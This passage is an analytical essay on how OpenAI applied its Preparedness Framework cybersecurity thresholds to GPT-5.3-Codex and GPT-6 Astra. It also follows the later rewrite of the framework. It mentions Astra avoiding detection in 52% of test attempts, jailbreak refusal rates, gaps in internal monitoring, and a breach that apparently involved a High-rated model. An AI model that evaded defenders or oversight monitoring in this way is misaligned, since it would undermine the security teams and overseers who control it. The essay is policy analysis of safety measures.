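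So the case for Critical depends on the exploit route and on a fairly generous reading of "many". OpenAI's experts described two hardened targets, and Irregular's findings cover several other kinds of product that were perhaps not fully hardened. There is less evidence on the operations route. CyScenarioBench is the closest test of it, and on Irregular's shorter challenges Astra avoided detection in 52% of attempts, about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The challenges may have changed in between, but the figure is not evidence that Astra had become good at hiding from defenders.

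### What the 2023 wording would have made of Astra

By the exploit route, Astra would have been High in 2023, but not Critical. The browser attack is a good example of what the beta called a high-value exploit against a hardened target. But Astra failed on 12 of 22 targets in one of OpenAI's own tests, so it could not exploit "all software projects". Astra could still have been Critical by the operations route, which did not change, but OpenAI published no attack on a hardened organisation's network that would show this.

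OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in 2026, though the model probably fell below the 2023 definition of High. Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, probably met the 2023 definition of High. Judging by these two models, OpenAI now rates cyber capabilities about one level higher than it would have under its 2023 definitions. Part of that difference comes from the precautionary rule OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said Astra had met the Critical threshold, so in that case the difference comes from the threshold's wording.

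### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The release showed that a Critical rating, like a High one since 2025, does not prevent OpenAI from releasing a model.

OpenAI also made the same argument for release, judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the phrase that version 2 uses for High. It had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen the safeguards. In the September announcement, OpenAI described what it had done for this model, but not a general standard that the next Critical model would have to meet.

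The safeguards keep most of Astra's hacking ability from ordinary users. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit with its normal protections, compared with 92% for members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. On a set of jailbreaks aimed at hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These refusal rates don't include the effect of separate monitors that also check conversations.

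OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored all internal use in which the model had tools, and required it to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. In February, OpenAI had disputed that its framework required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. It accepted that the framework required safeguards for Astra even when the model was only used internally, citing its cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously.

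In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI also borrowed from the definition of High. For each disaster it considered, such as an exploit that spreads by itself between computers, OpenAI asked whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. That is close to asking whether the model eases a bottleneck, which is part of the definition of High but not of Critical.

### High after Astra

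OpenAI still uses the High level, but now for its cheaper models. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, treated both as High in cybersecurity, and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors.

It has become less clear how OpenAI would recognise a model below High. OpenAI retired two of the three tests it had used in February, its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, because recent models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, the biology section has separate headings for tests of High and Critical, but the cybersecurity section has headings only for tests of Critical and "additional informational assessments". This makes sense when nearly all of OpenAI's new models are past the High threshold, but a way to recognise models below it would matter again if OpenAI wanted to argue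 that a small model was safe enough to release without High safeguards.

### Did High come too late?

Before any model reached High, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that OpenAI had set that cyber threshold too high. If he was right, High would leave little room to prepare before Critical. Zach Stein-Perlman was instead concerned about Critical, writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "sounds extremely high".

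A model reached Critical less than 17 months after he wrote that, probably mainly because the models improved so quickly. The threshold may also have been lower than it sounded, since "many" doesn't specify a number, but the browser attack would have impressed any reader in April 2025.

Mowshowitz's worry was more justified about time than about ability. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High soon enough, because its precautionary rule applied to a model that was failing every long attack. But six months was too little time to prepare for Critical. OpenAI says that before the breach it monitored its internal coding agents and largest training runs, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It then had to pause work while it built the missing isolation and monitoring. It could have started much of this in February, when it first conceded that its internal monitoring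 fell short.

The breach is harder to interpret. It involved at least one model that OpenAI rated only High, which suggests that serious incidents can happen well before a model reaches Critical. OpenAI replied, in effect, that the threshold was not the problem, because it later tested its production safeguards from that time against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it. If that is correct, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to its own tests, and a lower threshold would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to apply them there.

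### The rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It planned to revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training as well as release. Axios linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and noted that most of the document dated back to 2023. In the cybersecurity category, the operations route to Critical does date from then, but OpenAI reworded the definition of High in 2025. It did not say in August whether it would change that definition again.

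OpenAI has since published several pieces of the new approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), it argued that developers should have to document the case for safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes safeguards at each stage from research through internal use to public release, but OpenAI did not present it as a new version of the Preparedness Framework. The GPT-6.2 card, published a day earlier, still sorts models by the three Tracked Categories and the levels High and Critical.

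As of 5 December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3, so the April 2025 wording still defines High in cybersecurity. That wording refers to "existing bottlenecks" without giving a date for "existing".
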